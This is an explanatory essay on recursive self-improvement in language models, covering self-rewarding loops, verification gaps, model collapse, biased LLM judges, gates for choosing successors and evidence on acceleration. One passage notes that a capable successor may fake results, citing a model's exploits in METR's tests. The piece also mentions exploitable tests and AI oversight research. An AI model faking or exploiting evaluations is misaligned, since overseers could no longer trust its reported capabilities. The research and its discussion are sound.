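If the judge stays weak while the writer improves, the loop will soon run out of useful feedback. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) describes an attempt to train both. One model, Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, writes seven answers to each prompt and grades each of them 11 times. For the answer with the most varied grades, the same model compares pairs of its own judgments and chooses the one it considers more accurate. Training favours the better judgments as well as the better answers. To stop answers from getting longer, the method picks the shortest of the top-scoring answers as the winner.

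Over four rounds, the model's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo rose from 22.9% to 39.4%. Self-rewarding with the same length control reached 35.5%. On harder prompts, the two methods scored 29.1% and 27.3%, a difference within the margin of error.

Training for the judge stopped after the first two rounds because the judge of judgments had become badly biased. When two judgments gave different grades, it preferred the one with the higher grade 63% of the time in the first round and almost 98% in the second. The average grade rose from 4.1 to more than 4.7 out of 5, which left little room to tell good answers from very good ones.

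However, an outside judge isn't automatically better, because it also has to be accurate. When the researchers replaced the model's own grades with those of a separate reward model four times its size, the win rate after one round was 24.6%, compared with 27.9% for the full method. They suspect that the reward model favoured long answers.

### Measuring the gap between writing and judging

A direct way to find out whether a loop can work is to measure how much better the answers become when the model keeps only those it approves of. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, call this the generation–verification gap:

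gap = average quality of the answers the judge keeps − average quality of all the answers.

Suppose a model answers 40 of 100 questions correctly. When it judges its own answers, it approves 36 of the 40 right ones and 30 of the 60 wrong ones. Of the 66 answers it keeps, 54.5% are right, a gap of 14.5 points over its original accuracy. If training reproduces the kept answers well, accuracy rises by about that amount. The gap would be zero if the model approved every answer.

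Song and colleagues measured the gap in several families of open models, using 128 answers to each question. It depended heavily on the task:

- On school mathematics, most medium and large models had a positive gap when they wrote out their reasoning before judging. The smallest models had none.
- On factual questions, the gap was below one point for every model in one family, although the largest got 41% of the answers right. A model that has never learned a fact can't recognise it either.
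- On small sudoku puzzles, a model with 72 billion parameters solved 8.8%, and 25.8% of the solutions it approved were right. Smaller models gained nothing, although checking a sudoku takes much less computation than solving one.

The sudoku result shows that a model can fail to check a task that is easy to check in principle. Larger models also closed a greater share of the distance to a perfect score, at least with the more stable methods of judging. Combining methods helped too. For the largest Qwen-2 model, three ways of judging had gaps between 2.1 and 2.5 points on their own, and keeping only the answers that passed all three gave a gap of 3.65.

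When Song and colleagues repeatedly trained models on their own approved answers to GSM8K problems, the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at about the same speed for models with 7 billion and 72 billion parameters. Some of the early gain came from the smaller models learning to present answers in the required format, much as the hyperagents did on paper review, rather than from better mathematics.

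The models' answers also became less varied. A single attempt was more likely to succeed after training, but the chance that at least one of many attempts would succeed fell. The judge had probably rejected some unusual but correct answers, and training then made such answers rarer.

### Sharpening

These loops receive no outside information after the first examples. Processing data can't create new information (a theorem called the data-processing inequality), so it is puzzling that accuracy rises at all.

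*Self-Improvement in Language Models* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2024) explains the improvement from self-training as "sharpening". A model may give the right answer a higher probability than any other and still seldom produce it, because it generates text one piece at a time and the probability is spread over many answers. Calculating a given answer's probability takes little computation, but finding the most probable answer can be intractable. Self-training moves probability towards answers the model already rates highly.

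One version of such training can be written in one line:

new probability ∝ old probability × e^(reward/β),

where β controls how far the model may move from its starting point. The simplest reward is the logarithm of the model's own probability for the answer. With β = 1, each round then squares the probabilities and rescales them to add up to 100%. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) analyses a loop of this sort, in which the reward always comes from the current model.

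Suppose a model gives one answer a probability of 40% and three others 20% each. After one round of judging its own answers, the first answer's probability rises to 57%, after two rounds to 84% and after three to 99%. If that answer is right, accuracy on the question rises from 40% to 99%. If one of the others is right, accuracy falls from 20% to 0.4%. Repeated judging improves overall accuracy if the model's most likely answers are right often enough, but after three rounds, further rounds change very little.

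The model can get the same improvement without training by writing 50 answers and keeping the one it considers most probable. Huang, Block and colleagues found that this often beat the model's ordinary answers in tests of seven models on six tasks. It takes 50 times as much computation for every question, whereas a trained model produces such an answer in one attempt. Sharpening therefore saves computation on answers the model could already find with enough attempts. In their theory, it works reliably when the starting model already gives good answers a reasonable probability.

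### When a model's own output degrades it

Training a model on data it generated can also make it worse, a problem researchers call model collapse. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues showed this in *Nature* in 2024 by training each generation of a small language model on text from the previous one. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval buildings led to a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

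A model that learns from its own output can become less accurate even without a biased judge. Suppose a model consists of one number, the average height of 1,000 people. If we use it to generate 1,000 heights, calculate a new average from those, and repeat, every round adds a new random error to the old ones. After 20 rounds, the expected squared error is 20 times what it was after the first.

The total error stays limited if each round keeps all the earlier data, including the real measurements. New errors then affect a smaller share of the data each round, and their contribution to the squared error shrinks to 1/4 in the second round, 1/9 in the third and so on. The total squared error never exceeds about 1.64 times the first round's, however many rounds follow. In 2024, Matthias Gerstgrasser and others found the same limit for a standard statistical model. They also found that language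 models avoided collapse when new data was added to the old instead of replacing it.

Keeping the real data prevents the damage but doesn't teach the model anything new. The other main protection is to filter the generated data, which Song and colleagues describe as one of the most effective methods if the verifier is reliable.

### What an outside verifier adds

A verifier outside the model adds information that the model doesn't have. Suppose a model gives a wrong answer a probability of 30% and the right one 1%. Sharpening would make the right answer even rarer. If a program can check answers, the model will find the right one after about 100 attempts on average, and training on it makes it more likely. The model still has to produce the right answer occasionally. If the probability were one in a billion, there would almost never be a correct answer to train on.

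Code execution is the most widely available verifier, and its error messages often show what to fix. A proof checker is stricter. Google DeepMind trained AlphaProof on about 80 million mathematical statements in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. Only proofs that passed the check counted as successes. In 2024, AlphaProof and a geometry system together reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. In games such as Go, the rules determine who won, so they can serve as the verifier.

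These verifiers cover only part of what people want from language models. A proof checker, for example, can't check whether the formal statement matches the question someone meant to ask. People, or models trained to imitate them, still judge essays and legal advice.

### Why the gains level off even with a perfect verifier

An outside verifier doesn't remove every limit. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Task-Centric Theory for Iterative Self-Improvement with Easy-to-Hard Curricula*, analysed a loop in which a model answers n questions per round, a verifier keeps the correct answers, and the model trains on those. If x is the model's current accuracy, it has about n × x correct answers to learn from. Leaving out a small correction, they prove that with high probability

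next accuracy ≥ 1 − γ − A/√(n × x),

where γ is the small share of questions on which the model does unusually badly, and A depends on how many different models the training could produce.

A more accurate model gets more correct answers to train on, so each gain helps to produce the next. But the effect weakens as x grows, since x can't exceed 1. For example, if γ is 0.05, A/√n is 0.25 and the model starts at 20% accuracy, its guaranteed accuracy rises to 39%, 55%, 61% and 63% over four rounds, and never passes 64%. If the model starts below about 8%, the formula guarantees no progress, because there are too few correct answers to learn from. With four times as many questions per round, the limit rises to 81% and the minimum starting accuracy falls to about 2%.

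These are guarantees, so a real model may do better. The theory also assumes that training keeps the model close to where it began. Still, it explains why a loop with fixed questions and a fixed budget slows down even when its verifier makes no mistakes.

Harder questions can restart progress. Liu and colleagues compared a fixed mixture of questions with a curriculum that moves from easy to hard, and derived conditions under which the curriculum has the better guarantee. The curriculum works best when difficulty increases at a moderate pace. If the steps are too large, the model gets too few answers right to learn from, and if they are too small, the order hardly matters. Their experiments on mathematical reasoning supported this.

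People usually write or select the harder questions, but a model can do that too if something else checks the results. In Absolute Zero (Andrew Zhao and others, 2025), one model invents programming puzzles and then tries to solve them, while a Python interpreter checks whether each puzzle works and whether each solution is right. To favour puzzles of a useful difficulty, the training gives the model no reward for inventing one that it always or never solves.

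## Can a system tell that its successor is better than itself?

In Absolute Zero, a Python interpreter checks the answers, so the model can learn from a solution that it would have marked wrong. A system without an outside checker has to judge candidate successors itself, even those more capable than it is. Some sceptics think this limits how far self-improvement can go.

### The case for a ceiling

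The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy raised this objection in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*. He argues that a system trying to raise its general intelligence would have to test for intelligence above its own level, and that nobody knows how to do this. Written out in full, the objection needs three premises:

1. To keep improving, a system has to pick out the better successors from all those it can produce.
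2. To pick them out, it has to judge how capable each one is.
3. Nobody can reliably judge an ability they lack.

If all three are true, a system can reject candidates worse than itself, but its choice among better ones is close to a guess. Improvement would then stall just above the system's own level.

Yampolskiy adds that changes usually trade one ability for another, so someone has to decide whether a system that is better at chess is preferable to one that is better at poker. Faults that do no visible harm may also build up over generations until they spoil the system's evaluation of later successors.

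He also sketches a proof that intentional self-improvement is impossible. If a program can write a successor that solves a problem, the program could already solve that problem by writing the successor and running it. This is correct only if time doesn't matter. If a program needs a year to write a successor that then solves each such problem in a minute, the successor is a large improvement.

Moser and colleagues prove that for any gate that always reaches a verdict, someone can write a candidate that the gate judges wrongly. The candidate runs a copy of the gate on its own code, then fails its task if the gate accepts and succeeds if the gate rejects. The same limit applies to a gate that tosses coins and has to be right at least two thirds of the time, because a program can work through every possible sequence of tosses.

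This result applies however intelligent the gate is, so it doesn't support the third premise. It also requires a candidate that can run the whole gate. If there are finitely many candidates, each with a time limit, the gate can run them all and correctly determine how each scores within that limit. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* similarly weakens its requirement in response to the Löbian obstacle, requiring only approximate trust in a successor over a limited period.

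### Reading the scoreboard

The third premise is false for many tasks. A weak chess player can't explain why one grandmaster's plan is better than another's, but can see who won. A person who could never have found a password can check whether it opens the file. In such cases the judge only needs to read a result that is determined by rules or by what happens in the world.

Testing a successor against the current system works when results are quick, plentiful and hard to fake. Long-term research judgment, the ability to choose problems worth years of work, meets none of these conditions well. Suppose the projects that the current system chooses succeed 20% of the time, and those that its successor chooses succeed 30% of the time. Detecting even this large improvement would take about 230 finished projects from each version, at the error rates used earlier for the coding agent. If each project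 takes two years, the comparison takes at least two years, and finishing it that soon requires funding all 460 projects at once. Someone must also decide which projects succeeded, and a result that looks minor may turn out to matter a decade later.

A capable successor may also be better at faking results, as GPT-5.6 Sol's exploits in METR's tests suggest. A test that gave reliable results for a weaker system may therefore not be reliable for its successor.

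### Go programs with and without a gate

Board games are the clearest example of a system identifying a better successor by its results. In 2017 Google DeepMind described AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned Go by playing against itself, starting from random moves. Its best network generated the practice games, and training on those games produced new networks. Each new network played 400 games against the current best and replaced it only if it won 55% of them.

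With this margin, a challenger of equal strength would pass by luck only about once in 40 attempts. The gate also rejected many slightly better networks, since one with a true win rate of 52% would pass only about one time in eight. These rejections did little harm, because training continued from the latest weights and a later challenger could pass once the small gains had added up.

The successor program, AlphaZero, had no such gate. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) explains that the program kept a single network, updated it continually and always used the latest version to generate games. In chess it passed Stockfish after four hours of training, and in Go it won 60 of 100 games against a version of AlphaGo Zero that had trained for three days.

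The gate was therefore not necessary for progress in these games, but comparing the two programs does not isolate its effect. *Switchable Lightweight Anti-symmetric Processing (SLAP) with CNN Outspeeds Data Augmentation* (2023) lists other differences between them, including how they chose moves in practice games and whether they used the symmetry of the Go board.

AlphaZero could do without the gate because the rules of the game shaped every update. The network learned to predict who had won each practice game and to imitate moves chosen by a search that looked further ahead than the network could alone. Its updates were therefore improvements on average, so the loop could survive some bad ones. AlphaZero still had an outside evaluator, since the rules decided who won each game. A loop with neither a gate nor outside results lacks this protection against bad updates.

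Other developers kept some kind of gate. KataGo, described in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019), required a challenger to win only 100 of 200 games. An equally strong challenger passes that test slightly more than half the time, and one with a true win rate of 47% passes about 22% of the time, so the gate mainly blocks networks that are much weaker. The program in *Improved Reinforcement Learning with Curriculum* (2019) instead played until a confidence interval for the challenger's win rate lay entirely above or below 50%. If the interval became narrower than ten percentage points first, the program kept the old network.

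Matches between versions can still fail to reveal a shared weakness. In 2022 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and other researchers trained a program to exploit KataGo. It won more than 97% of its games against KataGo playing at superhuman strength, by luring it into a blunder that human experts could also learn to provoke. KataGo had learned mostly from its own games, in which no opponent used the trick, so each new version could beat the last and still have the same weakness.

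### Judges that prefer their own answers

When no objective score is available, a self-improving system can ask a language model which of two answers is better. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, tested this with summaries of 2,000 news articles. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and a small Llama 2 model each compared their own summaries with those of the other models and of people, without being told who had written them. The models tended to favour their own summaries, most strongly when the alternative was written by a person. Their choices were also unreliable, as swapping the order of the two summaries reversed GPT-4's choice 25% of the time, GPT-3.5's 58% and Llama 2's 89%.

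GPT-4 could pick out its own summaries with 73.5% accuracy. Researchers then trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognise their own writing better or worse, and the models' preference for their own writing rose in proportion to how well they recognised it. When the researchers swapped the labels naming the writers, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 favoured the summaries falsely labelled as theirs in one of the two sets of articles. This suggests that recognition causes some of the preference. But there is no single correct summary to judge against, so a model may have preferred its own summaries partly because they were better.

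Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, tested whether models prefer their own answers out of bias or because those answers are better. They used questions with known answers in mathematics, factual knowledge and programming, and had eleven models compare their own answers with those of seven others. Models that solved more problems also tended to be better judges, with correlations between 0.71 and 0.90 on the three benchmarks. Strong models often chose their own answers, and that choice was usually correct.

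The result was very different when the judge's own answer was wrong and the other one was right. Qwen2.5-72B, the strongest judge, still chose its own answer 86% of the time in mathematics and 73% on factual questions. Weaker judges chose their own wrong answers less often. These cases matter most for recognising a better successor, because a successor improves on the current system by being right where it is wrong.

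Suppose that on 100 mathematics problems the successor alone is right on 15 and the current system alone is right on 5. Suppose also that the current system is the judge, and that it always prefers its own answer when that answer is right and prefers it 86% of the time when it is wrong. It will then choose itself on about 18 of the 20 problems that only one system solved, and a gate that relied on its judgement would reject a much better successor by a wide margin.

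The 86% comes from judges that gave a verdict immediately. Judges were noticeably fairer when they wrote out their reasoning first, and models trained to reason at length did best. So a judge can partly overcome its first answer, at least where careful reasoning exposes the mistake. More reasoning seems less likely to help when the judge never learned the relevant fact.

These two studies give the sceptical argument some support. When a model judges by opinion, its skill as a judge follows its skill at the task fairly closely, roughly as the third premise predicts.

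### Judges that share the same mistakes

A natural remedy is to use a different model as the judge, but that model may have similar weaknesses. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how much the mistakes of two models overlap, beyond what their accuracy alone would produce. Two independent models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions by chance. The basic measure is

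similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement),

so if they actually agree on 91%, their similarity is 0.5. The researchers refined this to count two different wrong answers as a disagreement and to include how confident each model was.

Nine models marked the written answers of 39 models to several thousand difficult questions, without an answer key. Judges gave higher marks to models more like themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84 between similarity and marks. Some of the higher marks were deserved, because accurate models tend to resemble good judges, but the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65 after correcting for accuracy. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71% of the answers from a much smaller Qwen model as correct, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On a multiple-choice version of the test, however, the small model scored 41% and the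 Llama model 51%.

The researchers also compared 130 models and found that the more accurate models' mistakes overlapped more, even when different companies had made the models. Later in 2025, Elliot Kim and other researchers compared more than 350 models and again found that the errors of larger and more accurate models were highly correlated. On one set of tests, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time.

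Shared mistakes also weaken panels of judges. If three judges are each wrong 20% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority verdict is wrong about 10% of the time. If they always make the same mistakes, the panel is wrong 20% of the time, no better than a single judge. In a self-improvement loop, the successor usually inherits much of the current system, so the two will be very similar. A judge biased towards systems like itself would tend to favour candidates that keep its own mistakes over equally good ones that correct them. Goel and colleagues did not test this directly, and they note that their results show correlation rather than cause.

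### What a weak supervisor can teach

A system may be able to train a successor better than itself without being able to judge it. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, used small language models as supervisors for much larger ones, as an analogy for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. A small model from the GPT-4 family, about as capable as GPT-2, learned a task from correct examples and then labelled new ones, with some mistakes. GPT-4 learned from those labels. The researchers measured success as

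share of the gap recovered = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor),

where the ceiling is the strong model's score after training on correct labels. If the supervisor scores 60%, the ceiling is 90% and the student reaches 75%, the student has recovered half the gap.

When GPT-4 was trained on a smaller model's labels for 22 language tasks, it typically recovered about half the performance gap between the smaller model and a GPT-4 trained on correct labels. With an extra training term that encouraged it to stay confident in its own predictions, it recovered nearly 80%. GPT-4 already knew a great deal from its earlier training, and the labels mainly showed it which task to do. The method worked poorly for training reward models. Burns and colleagues also warn that a future superhuman model might copy human errors more easily than GPT-4 copied the smaller model's.

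This is evidence that a supervisor can train a student better than itself, but a gate needs a way to tell that the student is better. Suppose the tasks are yes-or-no questions, as they were in this part of the study, and the supervisor answers 60% correctly. A student that copied the supervisor perfectly would agree with it on every question and also answer 60% correctly. A student that answered 75% correctly would agree with the supervisor on at most 85% of the questions, so a gate based on the supervisor's labels would choose the copy. The researchers could see that the student had surpassed its supervisor only because they had the correct answers.

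Goel and colleagues repeated the experiment with smaller open models on 15 of the tasks:

| Model | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Strong student before training | 75.1% |
| Weak supervisor | 79.2% |
| Student trained on the supervisor's labels | 82.5% |
| Student trained on correct labels | 86.3% |

The student recovered about 46% of the gap, close to the earlier result. It gained more when its mistakes differed from the supervisor's, because it then had more to learn from the supervisor. A supervisor and a successor built from it would have less to learn from each other, because their mistakes would be more alike.

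Disagreement between student and supervisor might in principle be a sign of progress. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) proves that, under certain assumptions, a student beats its supervisor by at least the amount they disagree. But a student can also disagree because it is worse, and the supervisor has no independent way to check that the assumptions hold. The paper also finds that the supervisor's accuracy limits the method, as does training the student too long on flawed labels.

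### A judge that only advises

A designer can use a model's informative but unreliable opinion without letting it make the final decision. Gao and colleagues do this in TRUST, the gate that limits the expected share of bad changes among those accepted. Before each test, a language model reads the proposed edit and the results of earlier rounds, and weighs the likely benefits and risks. TRUST then multiplies the share of the error budget that the round would otherwise use by the model's answer. The test uses only the scores on the validation tasks.

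At the first round's default error level of 1%, the gambler in the betting test must turn 1 unit into 100 for the change to pass. If the model chooses a multiplier of 3, within the limits the designers have set, the requirement falls to about 33 units, but less of the error budget is left for later rounds. A small multiplier raises the requirement, perhaps so far that a candidate can't pass with the tasks available. Because the multiplier only changes the requirement, the model can come close to vetoing a change but can't approve one.

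TRUST's guarantee holds even when the model's advice is bad, though bad advice can still waste the budget on poor candidates or hold back good ones. Gao and colleagues accept that the model sometimes misjudges. They tested the advice on question answering with a DeepSeek model, and the final score was 44.91% (± 1.36) with the advice and 43.78% (± 1.18) without it. If the two sets of runs were independent, the 1.1-point difference has a standard error of about 1.8, so the experiment doesn't show that the advice helped. It does show a safe way to use a model's opinion, which is to follow it with a real test.

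### Successors that only opinion can judge

Whether a system can recognise a better successor depends on what the successor does better.

| What the successor does better | What can settle it | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Gives the same output faster | A clock | Almost none |
| Proves theorems | A proof checker | The formal statement may miss what someone meant |
| Plays a game | Matches | Both versions may share a weakness |
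| Repairs software | Hidden tests | Tests can be faulty or exploitable |
| Forecasts events | The events | Long delays |
| Chooses research projects | Hundreds of finished projects | Very slow, and people must judge the results |
| Gives advice on values or style | Opinion | No independent result |

For the first four, the sceptical argument mostly fails, because the current system doesn't need to understand how its successor works. For the last two, the argument does apply to a loop without outside tests. Such a loop can still improve by sharpening what the model already knows. Beyond that, the evidence on judges suggests that it would often reject successors for being right where it is wrong. It might still improve through luck or good training, but it could not reliably tell that it had.

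*MetaRSI / RSI2* (2026) draws a broader conclusion from a comparison of 22 domains: "Verification, not capability, sets the frontier." On this view, better verifiers would extend self-improvement to new areas. That fits most of the evidence here, though people may so far have built loops only where they were easy to build.

Another option is to test a successor on tasks that have clear results and trust it on related tasks that don't. A model that has become better at mathematics and programming may well choose better research projects too, and the correlation between solving and judging supports this to some extent. People similarly rely on exam results and track records when they hire researchers, but a new successor would have only the exam results, because a research track record takes years to build.

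## Do these loops speed up or level off?

A system can keep finding better successors and still improve at a steady or falling rate. If a coding agent gains two points in every round, the hundredth round adds no more than the first. Good's intelligence explosion requires each improvement to make the next one larger or easier to find. Checking for this means holding computing power, data and human effort constant, because AI companies keep adding to them, and that alone would speed up progress.

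### Growth that feeds on itself

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, call this self-sustaining acceleration. They start from algorithmic efficiency, A, which doubles when a new method halves the computation needed to train a model to a given level. In a simple version of their model, with outside inputs fixed,

yearly improvement in A ∝ A^ε.

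Suppose the level of a technology, A, improves by A^ε a year. When A is 1, it grows by 100% a year. When A reaches 4, it improves by 2 a year if ε is 0.5, which is growth of 50%, or by 8 a year if ε is 1.5, which is growth of 200%. Percentage growth therefore speeds up on its own only if ε is above 1. In industries from farming to semiconductors, economists have found values well below 1, so steady growth has taken ever more researchers. AI research may differ because better algorithms produce more capable models, which can help to find better algorithms.

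A benchmark percentage is a poor guide to whether these loops speed up or level off, because it can't exceed 100%. A fairer test compares how much an old and a new improver gain from the same starting point with the same budget. Zhang and colleagues did roughly this with their hyperagents. The learned improver had a large lead after 50 rounds, but the lead had almost disappeared after 200.

### Why a frozen model levels off

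The transferred hyperagents scored about the same after 200 rounds as after 50, in slightly different set-ups. It would be normal for scores to level off like this even if the improver never got worse. Suppose a frozen language model could solve 60% of a benchmark with an ideal scaffold. Its score starts at 20%, and each round closes 5% of the remaining gap to 60%. The score rises by about 26 points in the first 20 rounds, but by only about 4 in rounds 41 to 80.

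Gains level off for three reasons. Better tools let a frozen model use more of its ability, but once the tools no longer limit it, the remaining failures come from the model itself. On a fixed benchmark, the easy failures eventually get fixed, and some of the hard ones that remain may be faults in the tests. As the gains get smaller, a loop with a fixed budget eventually can't distinguish them from noise.

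Chen and colleagues call bounded self-refinement "convergent" because it works towards a fixed external standard. Open-ended self-improvement has no such end point in principle. Extra computation while a model is answering also brings smaller and smaller gains. In one analysis they cite, the best of 34 ways of using it scored 7.1 points higher than ordinary step-by-step reasoning, with about 20 times the computation.

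### Agents that edit training code

An agent can also change the code that trains other models, which could lead to a better successor. In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, released a simple system of this kind called autoresearch. A person writes the instructions. The agent edits the training code for a small language model, trains the model briefly and measures how well the model predicts text it wasn't trained on. The agent keeps the edit if the result is better and undoes it otherwise.

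In one overnight session, Karpathy's agent lowered the error from 0.9979 to 0.9697 bits per byte of text. It began with changes that an earlier session had found, such as halving the number of examples per training step. It then lowered the error further by adjusting the model's starting weights and a setting that shrinks the weights during training.

According to gu-log's *AI agent started tuning hyperparameters on its own*, the agent tried about 700 changes in two days and kept about 20. It found these changes on a model with 12 layers, and they also helped one with 24. *Karpathy Autoresearch Explained* reports that the time to train a model to the level of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, fell from 2.02 to 1.80 hours, or 11%.

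The accounts of these runs give no results for the kept changes across repeated random seeds, the numbers that set a run's random choices. This matters because the gate kept any edit that beat the best score so far. If all 700 edits had been useless, luck alone would have produced about six new records. The result on the larger model makes it unlikely that all 20 changes were lucky, but that test combined them, so a few useless ones could have survived.

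Fortune (2026) notes that earlier automated machine learning also ran loops of experiments, but tended to choose each change by random variation or evolution. Karpathy replied that an agent that writes arbitrary code and learns from earlier experiments is far more powerful than the old architecture search. He may be right, but a more powerful search doesn't necessarily accelerate. The small model that autoresearch improves doesn't help propose the next edit. AlphaEvolve's faster kernel did feed back into Gemini's training, but cut training time by only 1%.

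Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* gives figures for longer runs. The company had 18 models edit the optimiser that trains a small language model, in 153 autonomous runs, and scored each result by how much of a fixed gap the agent closed. The table shows some of the best runs, with first-day percentages calculated from the published scores.

| Model | Gap closed after one day | Gap closed by the end | Length of run |
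|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 41% | 82% | 8.7 days |
| Claude Opus 5 | 36% | 54% | 2.9 days |
| Kimi K3 | 24% | 52% | 3.6 days |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 16% | 39% | 3.0 days |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 19% | 36% | 6.1 days |

Each of these agents made more progress on its first day than on an average later day. Fable 5 closed 41 points of the gap on the first day and about five a day after that. Newer models reached higher levels, but those models came from their developers' training runs, not from the agents' work on this task.

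A July post by METR (2026) proposed comparing agents with people by cost, using an "expenditure horizon", the budget above which people become more cost-effective than an agent at the same task. On the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, each further 1% improvement costs very roughly $2,500 of human labour. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* called the first agent results underwhelming, but added that the newest models could change that. By April 2026 the contest's organisers had credited four recent contributions to AI agents, according to an earlier post by METR (2026).

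A-Evolve-Training is the closest thing to a complete loop in Chen and colleagues' survey. Over several weeks and four rounds, it ran the later stage of training for a model with 30 billion parameters, choosing the data and settings and deciding what to keep. It scored 0.86 on a public leaderboard where the best human entry scored 0.87, and came eighth out of roughly 4,000. During the run, its internal score kept rising while its outside results didn't, and the system began to treat a high internal score as evidence against a candidate. The correction is impressive, but people had chosen the objective, and four rounds are too few to show acceleration.

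### What Anthropic and OpenAI report

Anthropic and OpenAI have more evidence about their own research than anyone outside, and they choose what to publish. In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark describe a test that the company repeats with each new model. Claude has to speed up code that trains a small AI model as much as possible, and the code must still pass correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged a speed-up of about 3 times in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a speed-up of 4 times.

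The comparison between models is informative, but Anthropic warns that the result doesn't mean real-world training would run 52 times faster, because it depends on how slow the original code is. Cunningham and colleagues explain why a large gain on one part may speed up the whole much less. If training spends 50 hours on each of two processes and an agent makes one of them 52 times faster, the total falls from 100 hours to about 51. They expect "growth spurts" like this, which stall unless AI also improves the slower part.

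Another experiment gave agents more freedom. In April 2026, Anthropic asked Claude agents to find ways for a weak model to supervise a stronger one, and the agents designed every experiment themselves. They recovered 97% of the performance gap in 800 cumulative hours, with about $18,000 of computing, while two human researchers recovered about 23% in a week. However, people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the method didn't transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

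Anthropic also compared Claude's judgement with that of its researchers at 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn. A separate Claude model, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the AI or the researcher had suggested the better next step. Mythos Preview's suggestion was judged better in 64% of cases, up from 51% for the best model five months earlier. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had made a strong move, the models' suggestions were judged better only about 20% of the time. So the 64% doesn't mean that Claude's research judgement is better than a person's, though the rise from 51% may be real.

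In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research Claude does. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that the index uses a scale from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). At AL4, Claude "leads", meaning it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. The share of work at AL4 rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August, and none of the work was at AL5. Anthropic based the index on internal records such as Slack messages and used its own models to rate the work.

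The index measures who does the work, not how fast the research advances. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar point about capability benchmarks, which may not reflect real automation or its effect on progress. Spending figures don't measure progress either. A chart from OpenAI that Willison (2026) reproduced shows the median researcher's use of coding agents rising from almost nothing in February to about $600 a day in late August. That is an increase in research inputs, and it breaks the condition that computing power stay fixed.

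Both companies argue that the loop has already begun. According to Transformer's *The fuse is lit on the intelligence explosion*, OpenAI has said that GPT-5.3-Codex helped build itself, and the company is aiming for a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028. Favaro and Clark argue that most progress in AI comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, and that Claude does this well. Even if Claude never learns to choose good research problems, they expect each researcher to direct far more work than before.

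These claims are true if "recursive self-improvement" means any process in which models help build better models. In a note for METR (2026), two of the economists point out that some people use the term this way, while others reserve it for growth that is faster than exponential or fully autonomous.

### How strong is the feedback?

Cunningham and colleagues estimated whether the loop is strong enough to sustain itself. They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. Their condition is

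r × p × 6.5 > 1,

where p is the proportional rise in research effort from one more index point, and r is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. A 1% gain in efficiency raises the index by about 0.065 points. If each point adds 15% to research effort, that gain adds about 1% to research effort. With r at 1, this is just enough to produce another 1% gain in efficiency.

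They set r at 1 because efficiency and research effort had both been roughly tripling each year, so p has to be above about 15%. They estimated p from the 16-point difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8. Studies had found no clear benefit from AI assistance at the start of that period, and Anthropic's researchers later estimated that they produced four times as much with Claude. That is about 9% a point over the 16 points. An average of 15% would have required more than nine times as much output.

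The fourfold figure is probably too high, because it comes from a survey of staff and covers only human work, which is one part of research. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* gives a low-confidence guess that AI makes the work about 1.55 times as fast. The value of r is also uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues cite another estimate, in which efficiency now grows tenfold a year. Putting these alternatives into their formula gives the following results.

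| Assumptions | Needed per index point | Estimated per index point |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency triples yearly, fourfold output | 15% | 9% |
| Efficiency triples yearly, 1.55 times the output | 15% | 3% |
| Efficiency grows tenfold yearly, fourfold output | 7% | 9% |

The conclusion that the loop isn't yet self-sustaining depends on numbers that nobody outside the companies can measure well. The two economists describe their calibration as "very loose" and say they can't rule out a substantial acceleration. The feedback is probably getting stronger, since the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. An average over 16 points would hide a recent rise. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, also thinks AI has made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not by enough to cause a large acceleration.

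### Which limits come from evaluation?

Several of the possible limits have nothing to do with judging results. Some algorithmic improvements may work only at a larger scale. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme case,

capability = min(A, T) × T,

where T is training compute. With T at 10, raising A from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100, but any further rise in A does nothing until T grows. Research also needs computing power for experiments, and it is unclear how far extra AI researchers could make up for a shortage. Chen and colleagues cite a study of four leading laboratories in which one statistical model implied that they could and another that they couldn't.

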